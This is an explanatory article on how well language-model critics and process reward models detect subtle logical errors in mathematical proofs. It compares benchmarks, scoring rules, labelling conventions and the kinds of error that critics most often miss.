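# Subtle logical errors that step-level reasoning critics miss

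## What is a step-level critic, and what counts as a missed error?

A step-level critic is a language model that reads a chain of reasoning, usually a written proof or the solution to a mathematical problem, and judges which steps are wrong. The chain normally comes from another language model, called the solver. People can use the critic's verdicts to find steps that they should check themselves, to pick the best of many candidate solutions, or to reward a solver during training.

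People want critics because checking by hand is slow. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, needed more than 500 hours of expert labour to label 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, or over two and a half hours per solution. Nobody can do that for every derivation a model writes. A critic narrows the search by flagging a few steps for a person to check. If the critic passes a bad step, the person has little reason to look at it and will probably miss the error too.

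OpenAI researchers did much of the early work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques that help human evaluators. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT, a model for finding bugs in code, which also reported some that did not exist. In *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues credit both projects with showing that critiques improve as models become more capable.

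PRM800K, the dataset that shaped most later work on mathematics, came between those two. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems. A step was labelled positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The dataset holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team chose solutions that their current critic rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because the critic had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the right final answer, although 73% of the steps are correct. A critic trained on these labels, choosing among up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, picked one with the right final answer 78.2% of the time, more often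 than majority voting or a model trained on final answers alone.

### Three kinds of judge

Lightman and colleagues' critic is a process reward model (PRM). A PRM scores each step, usually between 0 and 1, and typically reads only the problem and the solution up to and including that step. Some PRMs return only the score. Others first write a short critique of the step and then derive the score from it, often by comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these generative. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built a PRM that also reads the later steps and its own earlier verdicts.

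A prompted critic is a general language model instructed to find errors. It receives the problem and the whole solution with numbered steps, then writes either the number of the first wrong step or a label for every step, usually with reasons. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. A solver had claimed that every root of r^k + … + r − k = 0 other than r = 1 has absolute value below 1. The critic cited the step, quoted the sentence, rated the error fatal and gave a counterexample: for k = 2 the polynomial factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root.

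A proof grader also reads the whole text, but it gives a single verdict or mark for the proof and may or may not locate the error. Graders and critics are closely related, because a critic's step labels can be turned into a grade by a strict rule that accepts the proof only if every step passes. Pandit and colleagues use this rule to score whole solutions.

### From step scores to a verdict

After scoring each step, a PRM must combine the scores into one number for the solution, and the choice of rule matters more than it might seem. For example, suppose two three-step solutions each need a score of 0.5 to be accepted.

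| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Solution A has one suspect step in the middle. The minimum and product rules reject it, but the last-step rule accepts it and ranks it above Solution B. Solution B has no step that stands out, so the minimum rule accepts it, but the product rule rejects it because multiplying three slightly low scores gives a result below the threshold.

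Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they read as the probability that every step is correct. The product and the minimum performed almost equally well when choosing among solutions (78.2% and 77.6%), though they noted that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Thirty steps scored at 0.97 each, for example, give a product of only 0.40. Practice still varies. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), in its comparison, uses the product for PRMs trained as correct-or-incorrect classifiers and the minimum for those with other kinds of score. The last-position rule comes from models trained only on final answers, where the last score is meant to cover the whole solution. If a PRM's last score covers only the last step, this rule ignores the scores of all earlier steps.

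The usual way to locate an error with a PRM is to pick the first step whose score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct steps, so a PRM's reported ability to find errors depends partly on the threshold chosen.

### A correct proof to work with

The running example is the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. For instance, when n = 5, n³ − n = 120 = 6 × 20. Here is a correct proof.

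1. Factor the expression: n³ − n = n(n² − 1) = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. The integers n − 1 and n are consecutive, so one of them is even. Hence 2 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1).
3. Dividing n by 3 leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2. If the remainder is 0, then 3 divides n; if it is 1, then 3 divides n − 1; if it is 2, then 3 divides n + 1. In every case 3 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1).
4. The numbers 2 and 3 are coprime, meaning that no integer greater than 1 divides both. When two coprime integers each divide a number, their product divides it as well. Hence 6 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1).
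5. By step 1 this product equals n³ − n, so 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. ∎

Step 4 needs the word "coprime". For example, 4 and 6 both divide 12, but their product, 24, does not, because 4 and 6 share the factor 2. Step 4 depends on steps 2 and 3, but step 3 does not depend on step 2.

### What labellers mark as wrong

That pattern of dependence is where labelling conventions part ways. Suppose a solver botched step 2 and left everything else as it stands.

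Under the first-error convention, the label is "step 2", and labellers don't judge steps 3 to 5. PRM800K mostly works this way, since its labellers stopped at the first negative step in the main phase of collection. Zheng and colleagues follow the same convention in ProcessBench because the correctness of steps after an error can be ambiguous. If a solver computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then uses the 2 without making any further mistakes, it is unclear whether the later steps count as correct.

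Pandit and colleagues label every step, and count a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from an earlier mistake. By this rule, step 3 of the spoiled proof is still correct, but steps 4 and 5 are wrong. Some researchers want a label for every step but have data that marks only the first error, so they fill in the rest by assumption. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), for instance, counts every step from the first error onwards as wrong, which would mislabel step 3. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may not match real reasoning.

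All three human-labelled datasets can count a true but unjustified step as an error, though their standards differ. Lightman and colleagues give a negative label to a step whose computations a reader cannot easily verify, even if the step is right. Zheng and colleagues count missing justifications as errors when they affect the validity of the solution. Pandit and colleagues are the strictest, and give no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the solver has adequately justified Y and applied it properly.

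Under first-error labelling, an unjustified claim in step 2 is the only error recorded for the solution, even if step 4 contains an outright blunder. Under the strict every-step rule, each later step that relies on the claim also counts as an error. A critic that overlooks one early gap can have four or five misses under that rule, so miss counts from the two kinds of dataset are not directly comparable.

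(All of these labels come from people. Many PRMs learn instead from labels that a program derives from final answers, which brings problems of its own.)

### Misses, false alarms and balanced F1

A miss occurs when the critic accepts a flawed step or proof, and a false alarm when it rejects a valid one. Lightman and colleagues give an example of a miss by their process reward model (PRM). Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with their original contents. The solver counted five favourable outcomes out of thirty, one per colour. There are actually ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved, and returning either one restores the original contents. The PRM accepted the faulty step and the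 resulting answer of 1/6, although the correct answer is 1/3.

Two rates summarise a critic's behaviour. Its acceptance rate is the share of valid proofs it accepts, and its rejection rate is the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Both rates also apply to single steps. The miss rate is 100% minus the rejection rate.

Papers differ on which class they call positive, and this changes the names of the measures. Pandit and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so the acceptance rate is their true positive rate (TPR), the rejection rate is their true negative rate (TNR), and a missed error is a false positive. Wang and colleagues, working on the same dataset, treat "error" as the positive class, so a missed error is a false negative and "recall" is the share of errors caught.

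Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can flatter a useless critic. In Hard2Verify, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps are correct. A critic that accepts everything, without reading a word, gets those 1,080 right and scores 58%. With PRM800K's mix of steps it would score 73%. The usual remedy is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates:

balanced F1 = 2 × (acceptance rate × rejection rate) / (acceptance rate + rejection rate)

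The accept-everything critic accepts all valid steps and rejects no flawed ones, so its balanced F1 is 2 × (1 × 0) / (1 + 0) = 0. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a critic that accepts 90% of valid steps and rejects 30% of flawed ones gets 45%, where an ordinary average would give 60%. The score is also the same whichever class one calls positive.

ProcessBench's F1 differs from the F1 of statistics textbooks, which combines precision and recall. It also differs from the headline score of PRMBench, a test set in which a language model inserted errors into correct solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the PRMBench score as the ordinary average of two F1 scores, one for flawed reasoning and one for sound reasoning. Scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench therefore can't be compared directly.

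### ProcessBench, the standard first-error test

ProcessBench consists of 3,400 solutions to problems from four public collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The critic must give the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. In one problem, the solver must find n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and gets 28 instead of 152. The label is 2, the step with the false identity.

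Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions, and a label was kept only if three of them agreed, out of at most five consulted. Even checking solutions was hard for them when they were unsure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues eventually gave them reference solutions. The experts never reached agreement on about 30% of the solutions, which were discarded. These may well have included some of the subtlest errors, which would make the benchmark a little easier than the full set of solutions it was drawn from.

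The reported score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, averaged over the four collections. A critic that rejects a flawed solution but flags the wrong step gets no credit, so a low score does not always mean many missed errors. Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM without access to later steps identified the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6%, and missed the error entirely in only 13.2%.

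In the original 2024 results, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, GPT-4o 61.9, and the best PRM then publicly available 42.1. Trained PRMs have since closed much of the gap. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 78.3, and in November 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported 74.3 and 75.8 for PRMs with 4 and 14 billion parameters, though o1-mini's 87.9 is still the highest score in their table.

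That may not be a ceiling, because the table includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers who test those models have tended to use other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, for example, didn't use ProcessBench because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to judge. A good score also doesn't carry over to harder material. Pandit and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the same first-error task in Hard2Verify.

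## How often do current critics accept a flawed argument?

Strong models accept between about 6% and 38% of flawed proofs, depending on the test, and weak ones can accept three quarters or more. GPT-5 accepted about 6% on one test, and its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, accepted about 38% on another. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two tests.

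### University-level proofs

The 38% comes from *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026). *QEDBENCH* uses 272 problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams in ten fields, including analysis, algebra, probability and graph theory, reworded so that solvers could not just recall a solution. Five models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Over more than 1,000 hours, 48 experts graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 means a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 means a flaw only in the exposition. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

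Seven language models graded the same proofs. The table gives the results for three of them. The experts themselves passed 67.7% of the proofs.

| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other numbers in the row and the experts' pass rate.)

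DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancel out. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 that the experts failed and fail about 83 that they passed, so the total number passed would differ by only about 45.

Some of the 38% may reflect different standards rather than overlooked errors. The experts' rubric let solvers skip steps that any specialist would find trivial, but Gonzalez and colleagues report that experts often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a solver used an advanced theorem to avoid the core of the derivation. A grader that followed the rubric might pass some of those proofs. But this difference in standards can't explain the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, since both were measured against the same expert scores.

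Graders were most generous in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 above the experts on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were too harsh, scoring proofs 0.15 and 0.14 below the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts accept routine steps in contour integration that the models penalise. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores were closest to the experts' across the widest range of fields.

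Part of this variation may come from how often solvers failed in each field. A grader can only inflate the score of a proof that deserves a low one, and solvers did much worse in combinatorics than elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed 27.3% of the time in combinatorics and 100% of the time in differential equations. A grader with the same miss rate in both fields would still inflate scores more in combinatorics.

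Stricter instructions barely changed the grading. The models also graded every proof with a course rubric, which penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' under the original rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. The experts had used only the original one, so a grader that followed the course rubric might well have agreed with them less. Average scores fell only slightly, with Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for instance, going from 0.957 to 0.926. Asking for a plain pass or fail didn't remove the leniency either.

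### Olympiad solutions

GPT-5's 6% comes from Hard2Verify. Under its strict labelling rule, 158 of the 200 solutions contain at least one wrong step and only 42 are fully correct. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics in 2025, including these:

| Critic | Flawed solutions accepted | Valid solutions rejected | Flawed steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 19.0% | 21.4% |
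| o3 | 24.1% | 9.5% | 37.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.1% | 2.4% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.7% | 2.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.0% | 44.4% | 77.9% |

The weaker general models fail by accepting almost everything. The Qwen PRM accepts most wrong steps, yet it also rejects nearly half of the valid solutions, because a solution averages about nine steps and one false alarm is enough to reject the whole solution.

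GPT-5 misses far more flawed steps than flawed solutions. A flawed solution here has about five wrong steps on average, counting those that inherit an earlier error, and a critic rejects the solution if it flags any of them. A critic can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the first wrong step, it answered correctly for 99 of the 158 flawed solutions.

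This partly explains the gap between 6% and 38%. A critic in Hard2Verify gets several chances to reject a flawed solution, whereas a QEDBench grader gives one overall score. GPT-5 also seems to have been more willing to reject solutions, since it rejected 14% of valid ones, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.2 Pro in QEDBench. The problems, solvers and experts also differ, so we can't say how much each factor contributes.

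### The newest models

The most recent scores are from *LeanPRM* (October 2026), in which Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues ran four commercial models on five tests. They also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter critic on the human labels in PRM800K.

| Critic | LeanPRM-Bench (all labels right) | Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy) | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench (first error found) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy) |
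|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Small critic trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, how often a critic accepts valid solutions and how often it rejects flawed ones, so random guessing scores 50. It gives only an upper limit on the miss rate, the share of flawed solutions the critic accepts. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 86.0 on Hard2Verify. Even if it accepted every valid solution, it would need to reject 72% of the flawed ones to reach that score, so its miss rate is at most 28%. For Claude Opus 5, the limit is 38%.

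These scores show no clear improvement since 2025. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify was 89.7, higher than any of the four newer models. That lead is small, because with only 42 valid solutions, three extra false alarms would lower a critic's score by 3.6 points. The prompts also differed, which can change scores considerably. Pandit and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 for finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8 just by asking it to label every step. One model family shows signs of progress, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 78.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 83.1.

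Results on IMO-GradingBench are even harder to compare across years. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from 1,000 model-written proofs for 30 olympiad-level problems, each marked out of 7 by human experts. They grouped the marks into four bands and asked models to name each proof's band without seeing a reference solution. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues only scored whether a critic could tell fully correct proofs from the rest. Their measure doesn't penalize a critic for mistaking a worthless proof for a partly correct one, so the rise from 54.0 to 85.4 is weak evidence of progress.

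Luong and colleagues also built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro that did have reference solutions and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. However, it sometimes missed high-level logical errors in individual proofs. Such a grader can rank solvers well but still be unreliable on a particular proof.

ProcessBench no longer separates good critics from mediocre ones. The small critic trained on PRM800K almost matches the Claude models on ProcessBench, but is close to guessing on IMO-GradingBench. It accepts about 79% of the IMO-GradingBench proofs, and only 30% are fully correct, so it accepts at least 70% of the flawed ones.

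PRMBench has a different problem, which is that very different models get nearly the same score. The four commercial models all score between 47 and 49, and an untrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scores 47.6. The benchmark's labels or scoring rule may be limiting the scores.

### The 26 proofs that all four models mislabel

LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs, half of them flawed. Its step labels come mainly from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran on a formal version of each step. Every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong, and a critic gets credit for a proof only if all its labels match the benchmark's.

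In one set of runs, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 proofs. If their errors were independent, their overall accuracy would produce fewer than one such proof on average. A shared weakness could explain this, but so could errors in the reference labels, because good critics would all disagree with a wrong label.

One of the 26 appears to be mislabeled. The problem gives 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26 and asks for a proof that the product of some four of them is a fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so the exponents in each number can follow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even, and the product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square.

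In step 5, the solver argues by induction that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so the solver sets that pair aside and continues. The step is labeled unjustified, but the induction works as written. Each removed pair adds 1 to the count and lowers n by 2, which lowers (n − 512)/2 by 1.

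The gap is in step 6, where the solver claims that these pairs give at least 737 different square roots. Two pairs can share a root, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, so they may well have been right and the label one step too early. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step, so they missed the error regardless of which step should be labeled.

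Another of the 26 looks more like a blind spot. The solver has to show that a sum of quadratics is zero at two different real numbers, but it stops at step 19, after introducing a symbol for a sum. All four models accepted all nineteen steps. Even if every step is true, the proof fails because it never reaches its conclusion.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained a critic on labels of this kind, and it labelled 8 of the 26 proofs exactly. This result is inconclusive, because such a critic learns the quirks of the labels along with the mathematics. The researchers attribute these successes, apart from the two proofs above, to the checker's conventions.

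There is more direct evidence that the labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed steps from the wider dataset without seeing their labels. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps labeled wrong to be sound. But Claude Opus 5 is also one of the four critics, so these judgments could reflect its own blind spots rather than bad labels. Human experts would have to recheck the 26 proofs to tell which, and the paper reports no such check. Without one, 13% is best read as an upper limit on how many of these proofs expose a blind spot common to all four models.

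### Planted errors and partial credit

Another approach is to plant errors, so that their location is known in advance. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the human-made part of Trojan-Bench this way. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors that should lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two annotators independently marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

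The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two graders' disagreements with those expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of proofs that got mark i from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each grader gave out the same marks in random order. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. A grader that gave every proof full marks would also score 0. Squaring the difference penalizes large disagreements more heavily, so giving 7 to a proof worth 1 counts 36 times as much as being one point off.

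The two annotators had an agreement score of 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

No model prompted in the usual way reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest, with 0.69 when its marks were averaged over 16 attempts. Without either aid, the best score was 0.53, from GPT-5 mini. There were only 48 solutions, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be due to chance.

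Averaged over 16 attempts, GPT-5 rose from 0.48 to 0.59 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, but GPT-5 mini fell from 0.53 to 0.43. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that smaller models treat the scheme as a list of points to award. GPT-5 was also more lenient with the scheme, marking about 1 point too high, compared with 0.6 too low without it.

A grader could find every planted error and still get a low kappa by deducting the wrong number of points, so kappa doesn't measure how often a grader misses errors. But a grader that routinely gives too many points is likely to accept some flawed proofs.

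### Labels, solvers and the age of the graders

Each of these tests has a different weakness. Expert labels are the most trustworthy, but experts disagree too. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement among people who mark competition proofs as simply right or wrong. So some apparent misses are probably the experts' mistakes, though too few to explain a rate of 38%.

Planted errors make it easier to tell what a critic should find, but they may not resemble the mistakes that solvers make. In Trojan-Bench, the same team planted the errors and produced the marks. The flaws in QEDBench, Hard2Verify, IMO-GradingBench and LeanPRM-Bench arose naturally, which makes them a better guide to real use. LeanPRM-Bench is narrower, though, because Claude models wrote all its proofs.

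The graders in QEDBench are also older than those in the October 2026 table. Nobody has published QEDBench results for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unknown whether the 38% has fallen.

Better critics may not lower the miss rate in practice, because solvers improve as well. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge one another's solutions. All three caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. If this pattern holds, miss rates measured on solutions from 2025 will underestimate how often critics miss errors in newer models' proofs.

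## Which kinds of error are missed most?

Unjustified claims are the most common error in the flawed proofs that critics accept. For the two models with the most detailed breakdown, they account for 46% and 40% of all misses. Solvers may make more of these errors than others, so the percentages don't show that critics are worse at spotting them. The studies that give a miss rate for each error type use errors that a language model planted. On one of these tests, PRMBench, three of the four commercial models were worst at noticing missing prerequisites.

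### AdvancedMathBench

The breakdown comes from *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, for which Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems taken from exams, textbooks and a university mathematics contest. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the whole chain of reasoning up to the first fatal error, one that invalidates the argument. They separately recorded recoverable errors, which a small correction would repair.

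In one problem, the solver has to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves around a given area. In step 5 it mixes up two sign conventions for curvature, which is recoverable. The fatal error comes in step 9, where it finds that any shortest curve would have to be a circle and concludes that the circle is the shortest, without proving that a shortest curve exists. A dataset that labels only the first error would have recorded only the sign error.

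Six of the eleven models tested as critics are shown here ("xhigh" is a setting for reasoning effort):

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
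| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs, compared with 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro in QEDBench. Part of this gap probably comes from how Kong and colleagues built their test. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each proof several times and dropped those with an obvious verdict, so the remaining proofs are unusually hard to judge. They also count a proof as valid only if the experts found no errors of either kind, so accepting a proof with one recoverable slip counts as a miss even if the argument is basically sound.

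### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

The last column of the table takes the critic's explanation into account. A language model compares the explanation with the experts' notes and gives each verdict on a flawed proof a score:

- 1 if the critic found every relevant error and raised no serious false complaint
- 0.75 if it found the first fatal error but missed a smaller one or added a minor false complaint
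- 0.5 if it rejected the proof but missed the fatal error
- 0 if it accepted the proof

(Kong and colleagues use slightly different rules when all the errors are recoverable.)

Across the eleven models, the average score on flawed proofs fell 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2, when reasons counted. Critics still earned half a point for rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so the share of flawed proofs they rejected this way could be anywhere from zero, if all the lost credit came from correct but incomplete explanations, to about 25%, if it all came from missing the fatal error.

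The drop was 18 points for GPT-5.5-xhigh but only 3 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude rejected far fewer flawed proofs, but its reasons for rejecting them usually matched the experts'. This matters when someone uses a critic to decide which steps to check, because a rejection for the wrong reason sends them to the wrong step.

### What the missed errors were

Kong and colleagues sorted the misses of GPT-5.5-xhigh and Intern-S2-Preview-35B into four groups, plus a remainder.

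| Group | Type of error | Missed by GPT-5.5-xhigh | Missed by Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| | Computational error | 15 | 32 |
| | False mathematical fact | 5 | 14 |
| | Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Structural | Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| | Citation error | 11 | 14 |
| Strategy | Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| | Wrong aim | 0 | 1 |
| Assumption | Unjustified assumption | 0 | 4 |
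| | Misapplied theorem | 1 | 1 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **112** | **251** |

Reasoning errors are the largest group, with 74 of GPT-5.5's misses and 152 of Intern-S2's. In these errors, the proof has a plausible plan, but a step is unsupported or wrong. In an unjustified leap, the solver asserts a non-routine conclusion without adequate proof, often with a word like "clearly". In circular reasoning, the solver uses the conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. The other two types involve something false, such as a wrong formula or a probability computed from the wrong row of a table.

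Structural errors account for 25 and 59 misses. An incomplete argument omits a necessary case, boundary condition or derivation, or stops before reaching its conclusion. A citation error credits a true statement to the wrong earlier step. For example, the factorisation in the proof about n³ − n is in step 1, so citing step 2 for it would be a citation error. Such mistakes are usually easy to repair, so some of the 112 misses are probably minor.

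In a strategy error, the solver sets out to prove the wrong thing. For example, one solver replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M and so never considered large negative values of x. In an assumption error, the solver adds a condition the problem doesn't give or applies a theorem where it doesn't hold.

Most of the errors each model misses can occur in a proof that contains no false statements. About 60% of each model's misses are leaps, circular arguments or incomplete arguments, while false facts and miscalculations make up only about 18%. This pattern fits the counts better than Kong and colleagues' conclusion that critics struggle with failures that require scrutiny of the whole argument. The counts only partly support that conclusion, since a leap or a miscalculation can occur in a single step.

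### A share of misses is not a miss rate

Suppose a set of flawed proofs contains 80 type A errors and 20 type B errors, and a critic misses 10 of type A and 8 of type B. Type A makes up 56% of the misses, but the critic misses only 12.5% of type A errors, compared with 40% of type B.

The counts in AdvancedMathBench are shares of this kind. Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the 888 proofs contain each type of error, so we can't tell whether leaps are hard to detect or just common.

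Both models judged the same proofs, so for each type of error, the ratio of their misses is also the ratio of their miss rates. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, missed 31% as many incomplete arguments as Intern-S2, 33% as many misread problems, 51% as many leaps and 79% as many citation errors. Its advantage was smaller for leaps than for incomplete arguments.

The counts also give upper bounds on some of GPT-5.5's miss rates. Intern-S2 missed 100 leaps, so the set contains at least 100. GPT-5.5 missed 51 leaps, so its miss rate for them is at most 51%. By the same reasoning, its miss rate for incomplete arguments is at most 31%. The true rates could be much lower.

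### Avoiding an error and spotting it

AdvancedMathBench also has 245 problems that test how well models write proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh failed on 94 of them. Strategy errors, often attempts to refute a true statement, caused 41 of these failures, while reasoning errors caused 26 and structural errors caused 2. As a critic, though, the same model missed 74 reasoning errors and 25 structural errors. Kong and colleagues infer that a model can avoid an error in its own proofs without being able to detect it in someone else's.

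That is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Several models wrote the proofs that GPT-5.5 checked, so it may have seen many more structural errors than it would make itself. An automatic verifier graded the proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote, so the 94 failures would not include any errors it overlooked.

Models that write more correct proofs also tend to catch more errors, partly because they are stricter with all proofs. Kong and colleagues ranked the eleven models on the same 31 doctoral-level problems by how often they wrote a correct proof and by how often they rejected a flawed one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation between writing correct proofs and accepting valid ones was −0.49, so the better writers also tended to reject more valid proofs.

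### PRMBench: miss rates for planted errors

Calculating a miss rate for each type of error requires knowing how many errors of that type there were to find. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, ensured this by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular kind of error. The benchmark has 6,216 problems in nine categories, one of which contains only correct alternative solutions and so tests for false alarms.

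The table gives PRMScores, which average two F1 scores, along with miss rates for individual steps.

| Category | Human score | GPT-4o score | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B score | GPT-4o miss rate | Qwen PRM miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 57.0 | 50.4 | 29.6% | 94.6% |
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 33.8% | 77.2% |
| False statements | 84.8 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 44.6% | 49.4% |
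| Contradictions between steps | 85.0 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 25.7% | 45.5% |
| Rules from another domain | 81.3 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 19.6% | 41.3% |
| Confident false statements | 86.1 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 43.5% | 35.9% |
| Missing prerequisites | 81.6 | 62.5 | 60.3 | 65.3% | 75.9% |
| Subtly altered statements | 82.1 | 65.7 | 71.2 | 60.7% | 55.7% |
| Correct alternative solutions | 96.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | – | – |
| **Overall** | **83.8** | **66.8** | **68.2** | **41.8%** | **61.3%** |

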